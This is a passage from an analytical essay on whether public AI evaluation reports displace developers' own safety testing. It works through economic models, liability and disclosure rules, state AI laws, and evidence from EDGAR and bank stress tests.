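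All of these experiments are about one person's attention, and a company's testing budget is a different kind of decision, so they are better evidence about the general weaknesses of entropy costs than about how developers respond to reports. An experienced red team deciding what to test next might balance costs and benefits roughly as the theory predicts, but a team with only a few days before a release might not.

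### Searching for the worst case

The theory treats a test as a noisy measurement that improves steadily with repetition. This suits a question about an average, such as how often ordinary attacks on a model succeed. If the true rate is 2%, an estimate from 1,000 attempts has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, and 4,000 attempts halve that error.

A red-teamer looking for the worst case needs only one success. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a severe flaw, and that if the flaw exists, one attempt in 1,000 will expose it. The developer should lower its estimate to 27% after 1,000 failed attempts and to 5% after 3,000. A single success at any point raises it to 100%.

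If an outside group publishes 1,000 failed attempts, the developer needs 1,000 fewer of its own to reach the same confidence. This is the same one-for-one exchange as before, but in attempts instead of bits. However, it assumes that each attempt is an independent draw with the same chance of success. Thousands of attempts using the same few techniques are much weaker evidence than thousands of different ones, and a developer reading a report may not know which kind it describes. FAR.AI cautions that its failure to find a universal jailbreak for two of the models doesn't certify them as safe.

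Pomatto and colleagues compare two tests of the claim that all swans are white. The first occasionally finds a black swan if there are any, and the second would occasionally prove that there are none if that is true. Anybody can do the first by looking at swans, but it isn't clear how anyone would do the second. If both possibilities are equally likely, an entropy cost is the same for both tests. With one choice of coefficients, Pomatto and colleagues' cost is about four times as high for the second test as for the first if each has a 1% chance of a decisive result, and about six times as high if the chance is 0.1%. A developer that wants to show its model has no severe flaw has the same problem as someone trying to prove that there are no black swans.

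Public scores are a poor substitute for this kind of search. Two models could each fail on 2% of the attacks in a public tracker, while only one has a flaw that an expert could exploit every time. Capability scores are even less useful, since Davies reports that they explain only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks. In the one-hazard example, even a perfectly accurate capability score would then provide only 0.07 bits about what the developer wants to know. A report that describes a specific flaw can replace the search for that flaw, but the developer still has to look for others.

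### Fixed costs

A developer needs staff, secure computing and test environments before it can test anything. Neither an entropy cost nor a constant price per unit of precision includes these fixed costs, and Pomatto and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not suit cases where they are large.

With no rivals, β = 1, λ = 0.25 and a public precision of 2, the developer's expected loss without testing is 0.5. The best amount of testing reduces the total of expected loss and testing costs to 0.298, a saving of 0.202. If a report raises public precision to 4, testing saves only 0.038. Now suppose that running a testing programme also has a fixed cost of 0.1. The developer would then test only if there were no report. The half-bit report therefore eliminates one bit of testing, and the developer's total information falls from 1 bit to 0.5.

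Even a weaker report would lead the developer to close the programme, which happens once public precision passes about 2.8 and the report provides only a quarter of a bit of information. The variance of the developer's belief is then about 0.36, almost three times what it was with no report. The developer is still better off than before because it no longer pays for testing, but its safeguards fit the hazard much less well.

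A fixed cost can also make a report on one hazard reduce testing for another. With no reports, a programme that tests for two independent hazards like this one saves the developer 0.403. A report that raises public precision on the cyber hazard to 4 reduces the saving to 0.240. If the programme has a fixed cost of 0.3, the developer then closes it and stops testing for the biological hazard too, although the report contains no information about biology. Without the fixed cost, the cyber report would not affect biological testing.

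This could produce more crowding-out than anything else in the single-developer examples, but it probably isn't a serious danger at the largest companies. They have already spent the money on test environments, so only the cost of upkeep affects whether they continue. They also spread that cost over many hazards and successive models, so a single report is unlikely to make the whole programme a waste. But a good public report might lead a smaller developer that hasn't yet set up a programme never to start one, and nobody would notice the loss because no existing testing would stop.

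### Fixed capacity

A team that can provide only a fixed number of bits of information keeps testing as much as before but shifts its effort toward hazards that the report doesn't cover, so the developer learns more about those too. Suppose two hazards each start with a variance of 1 and the team can provide two bits. A one-bit report on the first hazard lets the team raise its testing of the second from 1 bit to 1.5, and the remaining variance of each falls from 0.25 to 0.125. A two-bit report on the first would let the team use all its capacity on the second.

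A limit on bits is a convenient assumption, though, and real teams have a limited number of hours. If every hour adds the same amount of precision, a team that can add 6 units provides one bit when public precision is 2, but only 0.66 bits when public precision is 4. The testers work as hard as before, but each hour removes less uncertainty because more is already known. This counts as crowding-out if testing is measured in bits, but not if it is measured in hours. The developer's total precision still rises from 8 to 10.

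A company's testing capacity is probably close to fixed in the last few weeks before a release, when it can't train new red-teamers and has good reason to use all the ones it has. Over a year or more, it can hire people, sign contracts with outside testers or buy more computing, so assuming a price per unit of testing is more realistic. Public reports might therefore have little effect on how much a company tests its next model and a larger effect on the size of its team two years later. Automated attackers weaken the limit even in the short run, since a company with enough computing can usually run more of them.

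### Alarming news

Real findings can leave a developer less certain than before, which is impossible if its beliefs are normally distributed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its model has a severe flaw, a belief with an entropy of 0.29 bits. If a public report raises the chance to 50%, the entropy rises to 1 bit, and the developer has much more left to find out.

The report can still be informative on average. Suppose it raises the developer's estimate of the chance of a flaw to 50% in about 8% of cases and lowers it to 1% in the rest. The average entropy after the report is 0.16 bits, so it provides 0.13 bits of information on average, even though it leaves the developer less certain in about 8% of cases.

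Whether this leads to more testing depends on the cost of testing. Suppose the developer loses 1 if it misses the flaw and 1 if it delays a safe model, and that a decisive internal test is available. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the developer would release the model without the test and have a 5% chance of losing 1, so the test is worth 0.05. The test is worth 0.5 if the chance of a flaw is 50%, and 0.01 if it is 1%.

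- If the test costs 0.1, the developer wouldn't run it without a report. With the report, it runs the test in the 8% of cases where the news is alarming.
- If the test costs 0.03, the developer would always run it without a report. With the report, it skips the test 92% of the time.

The same report therefore crowds in expensive tests and crowds out cheap ones. Full expert red-teaming is expensive and standard benchmarks are cheap, so reports like this might lead developers to run fewer benchmarks but do more red-teaming on the models that need it most. That would be fairly good, as long as the reassuring reports were accurate.

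### Skills that fade

Developers also get better at testing by doing it. OpenAI says it tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, then attacked it with the latest version of its automated red-teamer. Both tests required the earlier work. A company that stopped testing for a year would have no recent jailbreaks to check, its automated attackers would be out of date, and some of its best people might have left.

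This makes λ depend on how much the developer has tested before. Suppose that half a bit of testing on each model keeps the team in practice, and that λ doubles from 0.25 to 0.5 if the team does less. A public report raises precision to 8 for the current model, so a developer that thinks only about this model does no testing. If no such report is available in time for the next model, the developer starts with a variance of 0.5 again, but with λ doubled it does half a bit of testing instead of one. The one-bit report on the first model has displaced 1.5 bits of testing across the two models, and the expected squared error on the second has doubled from 0.125 to 0.25.

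A developer that looked ahead would avoid this. Half a bit of testing on the current model costs 0.087 and reduces the expected loss by 0.063, so it keeps the team in practice at a net cost of only 0.024 and saves 0.125 on the next model. The developer would therefore keep testing despite the excellent public report, which would displace only half a bit of testing in total. People who run a red team are likely to think this way about their skills, but an executive who approves the testing budget one release at a time may not.

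## Which other incentives raise or lower internal testing?

A developer that tests only to set its safeguards well has less reason to test after a good public report. Real developers also test because a missed flaw could drive away customers, lead to a lawsuit or prevent them from getting permission to release the model. Public reports make some of these outcomes more likely, which gives developers a reason to test more. But some rules reward companies for not knowing about their models' flaws, and AI laws mostly let companies decide how much to test.

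### Fear of exposure

A public report can embarrass a developer by revealing a flaw the developer missed. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a serious flaw, an internal test would catch the flaw 80% of the time, and public exposure would do the developer 10 units of harm. If outside evaluators find such flaws 20% of the time, the internal test prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.08 units of harm on average. If the evaluators improve and find them 60% of the time, the test prevents 0.24 units, three times as much. Better public testing then makes internal testing more valuable to the developer instead of crowding it out.

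This works only if the developer has time to fix the flaw before the report comes out, and only for hazards that outsiders test. The American centre found that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked much weaker on the centre's benchmarks than on the ones DeepSeek had reported. A developer that expects such a comparison has a reason to run harder benchmarks first. But it has no extra reason to check how its own staff use the model, which outsiders rarely see, and it might move testers away from that work. It could also train the model on tasks like the evaluator's, which would raise the score without the developer learning anything new about the model's dangers.

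### Customers and insurers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists users, investors and insurers among the people who need a reliable way to check developers' safety claims. Insurers could give developers a financial reason to test by charging less for well-tested models, but they would need to see the testing. According to the paper, public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether somebody softened or withheld bad results. If an insurer sees only a public score, it can base its price only on that score, so the developer gains nothing from the insurer by looking for problems that nobody else would notice.

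Brundage and colleagues propose independent audits, in which auditors would have access to confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it uses its models internally and makes safety decisions. The proposal has four levels of assurance. The best current assessments reach the first, and the two highest aren't yet feasible. An auditor can notice that a testing programme has shrunk, which wouldn't change a benchmark score. Audits therefore probably put more pressure on developers to keep testing than public trackers do, though they cost more.

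Customers may put less pressure on developers to test their models than one would expect. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that was about to license a new AI product when it found a clause forbidding any "test or review" of it. The vendor removed the clause after last-minute negotiations. The paper also mentions a leading law firm that tried out an AI assistant for more than a year, reportedly without rigorously measuring whether it helped. Customers like these are unlikely to notice whether a developer has tested its model thoroughly.

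When US federal agencies use AI tools in high-stakes settings, their contracts must let them test those tools. But Ho and colleagues point out that this requirement comes from executive guidance rather than a statute, so a later administration could withdraw it.

### Liability

Liability should lead to more testing because it makes the developer bear more of the harm it causes to others. In the one-hazard example with no public report, a developer does one bit of testing if it bears the whole loss from badly set safeguards, half a bit if it bears half the loss, and none if it bears a quarter.

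How a public report affects internal testing depends on the type of liability. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A developer that ignored a published warning would find it hard to convince a court that it had been careful, so under negligence an alarming report gives it a legal reason to investigate. A reassuring report could weaken that reason, because the developer could cite it in its defence.

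California considered making that defence much stronger. An early version of SB 813 would have protected developers whose models had a certificate from an approved private body (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If such a model injured someone, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. If this presumption had reduced the developer's share of the loss from 100% to 25%, the developer in the example would have stopped testing once it had the certificate, even if the certificate gave it no information about the hazard.

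Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, along with another that sets up a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The law creates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes the scheme as voluntary. The legislature's summary of the final version doesn't mention the presumption. A good assessment might still help a developer in court, but much less than the presumption would have.

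### A government that can intervene

Governments can also respond to what they learn about a model by delaying or restricting it, as the US government did to Claude Fable 5 with export controls. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (Nieto-Barthaburu, 2026) studies how the prospect of intervention affects what people choose to learn. Its main example is a forecaster of inflation. If the central bank is well informed and offsets most of the pressure on prices, inflation will stay close to 2%, so the forecaster has little reason to study the economy. The model also applies to other people whose payoff depends on both their own choice and an outcome that a policymaker can influence.

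Applied to a developer, the outcome *y* is

*y* = θ + *a* + ε.

Here θ is how far the hazard differs from what the public report suggests, *a* is the government's response and ε is noise. The government has its own findings with precision *h*, and its response is −*x* times its best estimate of θ. If *x* is 1, the government tries to cancel the hazard completely. If *x* is negative, its response adds to the hazard's effect.

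When public precision is τ, the government gives its own findings a weight of *w* = *h*/(τ + *h*). A developer that pays *c* for each unit of precision from its own tests, and wants to predict *y* as accurately as possible, should buy

*k* = |1 − *xw*|/√*c* − τ

units, or none if this is negative. The table shows the result for *c* = 1/256 and *h* = 2. In the last column, τ is 2 and the government also publishes its own findings before the developer tests.

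| Government's response | Developer's precision, τ = 2 | Developer's precision, τ = 4 | Developer's precision if the government publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*x* = 0) | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Offsets the hazard (*x* = 1) | 6 | 6.7 | 12 |
| Adds to its effect (*x* = −1) | 22 | 17.3 | 12 |

When the government offsets the hazard, the developer has less to predict, so it tests much less than it would without intervention. Better government findings reduce its testing further. At a public precision of 2, the developer does 2 units of testing if *h* is 6 and none if *h* is 14.

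A better public report tells the developer more about the hazard, which reduces its testing. It also leads the government to rely less on its own findings. The government then offsets less of whatever the report missed, so the developer has more left to predict and tests more. In the table, the second effect is slightly stronger, and the developer's testing rises from 6 units to 6.7. If testing cost four times as much, the developer's testing would instead fall from 2 units to 1.3. Nieto-Barthaburu finds that the overall effect can go either way. Even when testing rises from 6 units to 6.7, the developer's private information falls from 1 bit to 0.71, because each unit of precision removes less uncertainty when more is already known.

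Publishing the government's own findings has a larger effect. The developer can then predict the government's response exactly and has to learn only about the hazard. Its testing doubles from 6 to 12 if the government offsets the hazard, but falls from 22 to 12 if the government adds to the hazard's effect.

Which case applies depends on what the developer cares about. If *y* is the harm that the model does to the public, a government that restricts a dangerous model offsets the hazard. If *y* is the developer's financial loss, the restriction adds to it because the company also loses sales. Most companies would probably care a lot about the lost sales. A government's power to delay a release should then lead developers to test more, but it would also cause a better public report to displace more of that testing.

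AI developers have two reasons to test that the model leaves out. A developer can improve its safeguards, but the forecaster in the model can't change the outcome. A government deciding whether to allow a release may also ask to see the developer's results, a possibility the model excludes by assuming that the policymaker ignores the forecaster's predictions.

### Good scores and certificates

Companies also use test results to reassure people. If a public score already reassures customers and the board, internal tests are somewhat less useful for that purpose. The company may also prefer evaluations it expects to pass. Ho and colleagues describe a similar problem in the US government. A 1993 law required federal agencies to set goals and measure their results, and tried to link those results to budgets. Agencies learned to set goals they could reliably meet.

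A regulator's own test can reduce what a developer chooses to show it. Suppose a regulator starts out 50% sure that a model is safe and must be at least 80% sure to approve it. If the regulator can't test the model, the developer has to provide evidence. The developer could agree to publish the result of a test that every safe model and a quarter of unsafe models pass. A pass would raise the regulator's confidence to exactly 80%, and the model would pass 62.5% of the time.

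Suppose the regulator always runs that test itself. If the developer publishes nothing, it still has a 62.5% chance of approval. Any informative test of its own would lower that chance, because a bad result could lead to rejection and a good result wouldn't help enough to make up for it. A perfect test, for example, would reduce the chance to 50%. The regulator is therefore no better informed than before, although it now does the testing.

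In *Testing, Disclosure and Approval* (2020), Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier found that a certifier may receive less information from applicants if it can't commit in advance to how much it will test. An applicant that knows the certifier will investigate further has less reason to provide strong evidence at the start. Their result is about what applicants disclose, so a developer could still test privately, but it would have one less reason to do so.

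### When ignorance pays

A duty to publish test results can lead a company to avoid testing. The economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed this in 1985 for a seller whose customers can't see whether it has tested its product. Suppose customers would pay 10 for a safe model and 2 for an unsafe one, and think the two equally likely. An accurate test costs 0.5. If the company must publish any result, customers will assume that a model with no published result is untested and pay 6 for it. Testing would also bring in 6 on average, because the model would sell for 10 or 2 with equal probability, so the company would be 0.5 better off not testing.

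If the developer is allowed to keep bad results to itself, customers treat silence as a bad sign and pay only 2. The developer earns an average of 6 if it tests and publishes any good result. That leaves 5.5 after the cost of the test, which is more than 2, so it tests. If the law instead requires it to publish every result, customers can infer from silence that it hasn't tested, and they pay 6, the average value of an untested model. Testing would still earn only 5.5, so the developer doesn't test, and its customers learn less than they did without the law.

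Polinsky and Shavell studied the same problem for product risks in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). If companies know the same amount under either rule, mandatory disclosure is better because customers can use that information. But voluntary disclosure encourages companies to learn more because they can keep quiet about bad news. Polinsky and Shavell found the same trade-off when companies are liable for negligence. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference because a company pays for the harm whether or not it discloses the risk.

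This argument is strongest for flaws that are expensive to fix. In the example, if the developer could make an unsafe model safe for 1, testing would earn it 9 on average and it would test under either rule. The same is true of any fix that costs less than 7. The argument also assumes that customers accept a developer not reporting results. A frontier developer that usually publishes a system card would look suspicious if it suddenly had no results to report.

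The disclosure rules in California's SB 53 might discourage some tests. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish summaries of the assessments they conduct under their own safety frameworks, along with the results. The summaries don't have to include exploratory tests outside the framework, so a developer can look for problems without automatically having to publish what it finds. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer has to be careful what it says in public once it knows about a serious risk. It could more easily claim to have spoken in good faith if it had never looked.

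Under the law's separate rule for internal use, developers must regularly send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. Confidential disclosure is less damaging to developers, so this duty should discourage testing less than a duty to publish would.

### The burden of proof

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence object to outside evaluation. They argue that if experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, companies should have to show that their work is safe before they continue. They think outside evaluation reverses this burden by letting companies continue unless someone else finds evidence of danger. Evaluators can't prove that a system is safe, and the AI Security Institute doesn't try to certify any system as safe. The campaigners also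 think that evaluation has drawn money and talent away from efforts to pass binding laws.

If they are right, developers also have less reason to test. When release is the default, a company that doesn't look for a danger leaves its critics with less evidence and can point to evaluators who found nothing.

Brundage and colleagues reply that auditing "complements internal safety practices and external regulation." They also say audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply, which concedes part of the campaigners' argument. In their proposal, a company makes claims about its safety and an auditor checks them against confidential evidence. The company must still do the work that supports its claims, so it keeps much of the burden of proof. Other defenders of evaluation say that lawmakers can't require tests that nobody has developed, and that anyone who wants a new law already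 has to persuade legislators that it is needed.

This is a good defense of audits but a weaker defense of public trackers, because a tracker can buy access to a released model and score it without requiring the developer to show anything.

Moving the burden of proof to companies wouldn't fully protect internal testing either. A developer searching for a rare but severe flaw might need 3,000 failed attacks before it was 95% sure there was none. If the law required that much confidence before release, and an outside group had already published 1,000 failed attacks, the developer would need only 2,000 of its own. To protect internal testing, the law would have to require a minimum amount of evidence from the developer itself, not just a total.

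### What the laws require

In the one-hazard example, a half-bit public report reduces internal testing from 1 bit to 0.5. If the law required at least 0.8 bits of internal testing, it would fall only to 0.8. If the developer could count the public report toward this minimum, it would need only 0.3 bits of its own testing and would still do 0.5. Whether a legal minimum prevents crowding-out therefore depends on how much testing the developer would otherwise choose and whether other people's results count toward the minimum.

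The most demanding text on testing is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which treats model evaluations as a necessary part of assessing serious risks throughout a model's life. It expects developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods in many cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Few existing public reports would meet that standard, though a developer might argue that one did. Developers don't have to sign the Code, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

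The Code has an exemption based on a model's similarity to other models. According to an encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate a model unless it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends partly on benchmark performance, so public scores could help a developer qualify. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers also needn't publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports for similarly safe models. The exemption applies to outside testing and publication, so it doesn't directly allow a developer to cut its internal tests.

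California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and uses third parties to assess risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that the law lets companies design their own practices and gives government bodies power to check their claims. One of the main choices the state still has to make is how detailed the frameworks should be.

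SB 53 sets no minimum amount of testing. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a company's framework could in effect say "we do essentially nothing" about these risks. A company could also weaken an existing commitment by publishing a new version of its framework. It would have to provide a justification for any major change within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification.

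In 2026 New York replaced its original RAISE Act, which had required reasonable safety protocols, with a version very similar to California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same matters, which is slightly stricter than California's wording. The new version takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

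Both state laws let a developer meet some duties by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule is about reporting serious incidents. Neither law says that a public evaluation report can replace a developer's own test, though neither clearly forbids it, because each company writes its own framework. If a company promised to run a full set of cyber tests on every model, a good public report wouldn't release it from any of them. But a company could instead promise to consider outside results first and test only where they leave doubt, which would by design allow public results to replace some of its own tests.

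Outside audits could make it harder for companies to ignore their promises. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the law that passed doesn't. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York dropped audits too. Illinois kept them. Its law takes effect in 2027, and the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that independent auditors must examine both the company's internal controls and its compliance, and that the public will see a redacted report. An auditor could then reveal that a company had skipped tests it promised to run, though a company that had promised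 very little would have less to fear.

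## What has been found where crowding-out has been measured?

Developers have reasons to test both less and more after a good public report, and only data can show which reasons are stronger. Almost all the data are about stock markets, where researchers can count analysts and look at trades. The most studied case is EDGAR, the system that put US companies' official filings online for free in the 1990s. Some researchers found that it displaced investors' own research, and others found that it encouraged more of it.

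### EDGAR as an experiment

US companies have to send annual reports and other filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Before EDGAR, the SEC's online filing system, these filings were public but hard to get. The SEC kept one or two paper copies in reading rooms in Washington, New York and Chicago, and files often went missing. The alternative was a commercial database. Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng (2020), in *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, calculate that one database would have charged $145 in page fees for Ford's 1994 annual filing.

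Companies had already been reporting the same information before EDGAR, so it mainly changed who could read the filings and how soon. This makes its introduction a fairly clean test of the effect of publication, somewhat like a government institute starting to put its findings online after testing models privately.

The SEC moved companies onto the system in ten groups between April 1993 and May 1996, and free online access began in January 1994. Researchers could therefore compare companies that had just joined with similar ones that hadn't. If the average number of analysts fell by 0.20 at companies that joined and by 0.04 at the others over the same months, the researchers would attribute a fall of 0.16 to EDGAR. The SEC started with the largest companies, but Chang and colleagues report that the assignment was otherwise random. A recession or a change in the law could explain the results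 only if it affected the groups at different times, in the order they joined EDGAR.

### Did investors do less research?

Managers know their own company's costs and plans, but investors may know more about other things, such as demand across the industry. When investors trade on what they know, the share price moves and managers can learn from it. *More is Less* (Bird, Karolyi and colleagues, 2021) proposed that free filings on EDGAR would cause crowding-out by leading investors to study the company's internal information and put less effort into the outside information that managers lack. Managers would then learn less from the share price.

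Investors' research couldn't be observed directly, so the study measured how closely a company's investment followed its Tobin's q (roughly, its market value divided by the value of its assets). This sensitivity fell by 36.9% after a company's filings went onto EDGAR. The result was driven by frequently traded shares, where investors can hide their trades more easily and so had the most to gain from private research.

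*The Real Effects of Modern Information Technologies* (Goldstein, Yang and Zuo, 2020) found a smaller fall. The January 2022 draft covers 3,020 companies. Before EDGAR, a company whose q was one unit higher invested about 1.9 percentage points more per quarter, as a share of its property and equipment. Afterwards the difference was 1.5 points, a fall of 21%. Institutional investors, such as pension funds, reduced their share of ownership by 0.72 percentage points. Two estimates of how much trading used private information fell by 11% and 6%.

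If these results are right, public information on one subject displaced research on another, which doesn't happen in the entropy-cost model when hazards are independent. A possible explanation, cited by Goldstein and colleagues, is that by the time an investor finishes careful research, others have already traded on the filings and moved the price, leaving less profit. AI developers don't profit from their safety tests in this way, so this kind of crowding-out probably doesn't apply to them.

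The evidence also became weaker between versions of the paper. In the June 2023 version, Goldstein and colleagues warn that the 21% fall isn't robust to letting each company's sensitivity follow its own trend. The large number of controls may explain this, but they add that sensitivity could have been falling anyway. The later version has no section on institutional ownership or informed trading, and its abstract doesn't mention crowding-out. Its main finding is that companies invested 9% more after joining EDGAR, probably because they could raise money more cheaply and managers had better incentives. Bird and colleagues studied the same companies' response to the same event, so their larger estimate may have a similar weakness.

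Gomez (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure Dissemination on Information Asymmetry*, found signs of more private research. The estimated probability that some investors had private information about a company rose after it joined EDGAR. The information gap between more and less sophisticated investors also widened, most of all for companies whose annual reports were hard to read. The more sophisticated investors apparently used the filings in their own analysis. A developer's safety team might use a detailed evaluation report the same way, especially if it includes the test method.

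Goldstein's team and Gomez reached opposite conclusions about private information, using different statistical estimates of it. Both kinds of estimate come from trading patterns, and neither measures hours spent on research.

### Did analysts leave?

Researchers can observe financial analysts more directly, because analysts' published forecasts show which companies they follow. But two teams that counted analysts around the time EDGAR was introduced got opposite results.

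| | Gao and Huang | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Change in analysts per company | up 0.223, or 9% | down 0.16, or 7% |
| Accuracy of forecasts | improved | improved |
| Effect of analysts' forecasts on share prices | stronger | 11% weaker |

Gao and Huang (2018), in *Informing the Market*, also looked at individual investors, whose purchases became better predictors of later share returns. The improvement came mostly from the 12% who had traded over the internet. Gao and Huang conclude that free filings made research cheaper and so led people to do more of it.

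Chang and colleagues matched 2,158 companies that had just joined EDGAR with 2,158 similar ones that hadn't. They reproduce the rise in the number of analysts that Gao and Huang found only when they both stop matching companies by size and use the SEC's preliminary dates, some of which the SEC later changed. Since the SEC assigned companies to groups by size, the matched comparison seems more reliable. However, Gao and Huang report that their results hold when they match companies on size and other characteristics, so the disagreement isn't fully resolved.

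Both teams could be right about different companies. The average company that joined EDGAR in Chang and colleagues' sample had a market value of $199 million, compared with $861 million for listed companies in general. Free filings might have driven analysts away from small companies, which were barely worth covering, while making large ones cheaper to study. This would fit the earlier point that fixed costs make small testing programmes easier to displace than large ones.

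The number of analysts was also a poor guide to the quality of their work. After EDGAR, fewer analysts followed each company in Chang and colleagues' sample, but the average error in their short-term forecasts fell by 24%. Forecasts were usually too optimistic, partly because analysts wanted to stay on good terms with company managers. This optimism fell by about half, even when the researchers compared the same analyst's forecasts for the same company. Chang and colleagues think the main reason is that investors could now check forecasts against the filings. They found no evidence that the analysts' own access to the filings reduced it.

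Analysts became less careful where their work was harder to check. Their recommendations to buy or sell shares grew more favourable after EDGAR, by the equivalent of a one-step upgrade (such as from "hold" to "buy") at one company in ten. A recommendation is a matter of opinion, so it is harder to prove wrong than an earnings forecast. Chang and colleagues suggest that analysts moved their flattery from forecasts to recommendations.

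This is probably the most useful EDGAR result for thinking about AI developers. It supports both the idea that outside checks can improve private work and the worry that effort or honesty will decline where outsiders can't check, such as in a developer's internal use of its models. The comparison is loose, though, because the analysts changed how they presented their views, while a developer would be changing which tests it ran.

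### Evidence beyond EDGAR

*Information acquisition costs and price informativeness* (McClure, Shi and Watts, 2025) examines electronic filing systems in countries around the world. According to Watts's summary, investors gathered significantly less private information around earnings announcements after a country adopted such a system. The effect was strongest where the cost of getting filings had fallen the most. In an account of an earlier draft, McClure and colleagues reported that managers also learned less from share prices, especially in countries that seemed likely to benefit most from the new system. These results make it less likely that the American findings were due to something peculiar to the United States in the 1990s. However, countries choose when to adopt a system and may introduce other reforms at the same time.

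The wider literature on financial disclosure is divided. Aoyagi lists five empirical studies that are consistent with crowding-out and four that found the opposite, and thinks the evidence generally doesn't support a simple trade-off between public and private information. This count is little help in judging which studies are better, but it suggests that crowding-out isn't strong enough to appear everywhere.

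None of these studies can test the one-for-one exchange in the theory, because that would require knowing both how much information the filings gave investors and how much of their own research investors gave up. For example, if investors gave up a tenth of a bit of their own research about a company, that would be a full one-for-one exchange if EDGAR provided a tenth of a bit, but only weak crowding-out if it provided half a bit. A 7% fall in the number of analysts is compatible with either case.

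Aycinena and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with jars of coloured balls, which let them control exactly how much free information students received. But the experiment had no rivals or market, and the students bore all the consequences of a wrong guess, so it is better evidence about the timing of free information than about how much testing a company would drop.

### Companies reporting on themselves

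Company managers are a closer comparison to AI developers than investors and analysts, who study companies that other people run. Managers know about problems in their own business and can decide to look for more or to keep quiet. Researchers have better measurements of whether managers disclose the problems they know about than of whether they look for new ones.

Ni, Wang and Yin (2021) found that EDGAR increased the risk of a sudden crash in a company's share price. They think investors came to rely more on official disclosures, which gave managers a stronger reason to hold back bad news until it came out all at once. Chang and colleagues cite their own related work, in which EDGAR reduced crash risk because investors disagreed less. A crash shows that bad news reached investors late, but not whether managers had avoided finding it out, which is what a fall in internal testing would involve.

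There is some evidence that managers used their own information more. In both versions of Goldstein and colleagues' paper, investment followed share prices less closely after EDGAR and the company's own cash flow more closely. Managers may have turned to internal figures because prices had become less informative, or because investors could now check those figures more easily and judge managers by them.

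Publicity can also improve safety. Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett in which circulating mine-safety records more widely reduced safety violations. In mining, as in AI, a company's failures can injure people other than its owners. But the drop in violations doesn't show that mines inspected more, because they could also have fixed hazards they already knew about.

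### Bank stress tests

In a bank stress test, a regulator estimates how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The US Federal Reserve uses the results to set how much capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses) each large bank must have. Banks also model these risks themselves, so a public body and a private company are testing the same thing, as with AI.

In *Dynamism and Transparency in Stress Testing*, Guynn describes Feldberg and Metrick's distinction between publishing a stress test's outputs (the results for each bank) and its inputs (the regulator's models and scenarios). Feldberg and Metrick generally favour publishing outputs but think publishing more of the inputs would let banks game the test. Guynn questions this objection.

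The Federal Reserve had a similar worry and for years published only part of its models. It thought full disclosure might lead banks to adopt similar models instead of building their own ability to find and manage risks. The resulting "model monoculture" would leave every bank missing the same risks. Suppose the regulator and four banks have independent models, each with a 20% chance of missing a danger. The chance that all five miss it is 0.03%. If the banks all copy the regulator's model, the chance is 20%.

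Publishing a model can reduce research even if the model is bad. Suppose a bank's ideal amount of capital is the average of the true risk θ and the regulator's estimate of θ. While the regulator's model is secret, the bank can predict the estimate only by studying θ. If the estimate is right on average, the bank's target rises by one unit for each unit of θ (β = 1), so with the numbers from the one-hazard example it does one bit of research. Once the regulator publishes the model, the bank can calculate the estimate. Only the other half of its target is still uncertain, so β falls to 0.5, and the precision at which the bank stops doing research, 2β²/λ, falls from 8 to 2. The bank starts with a precision of 2, so it does no research, however inaccurate the regulator's model is.

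The bank copies the regulator in this example because the regulator's estimate has consequences of its own. Most public evaluation reports on AI models have no such fixed consequences. A developer would be in a position similar to the bank's if a government approved models based on a test the developer could run in advance.

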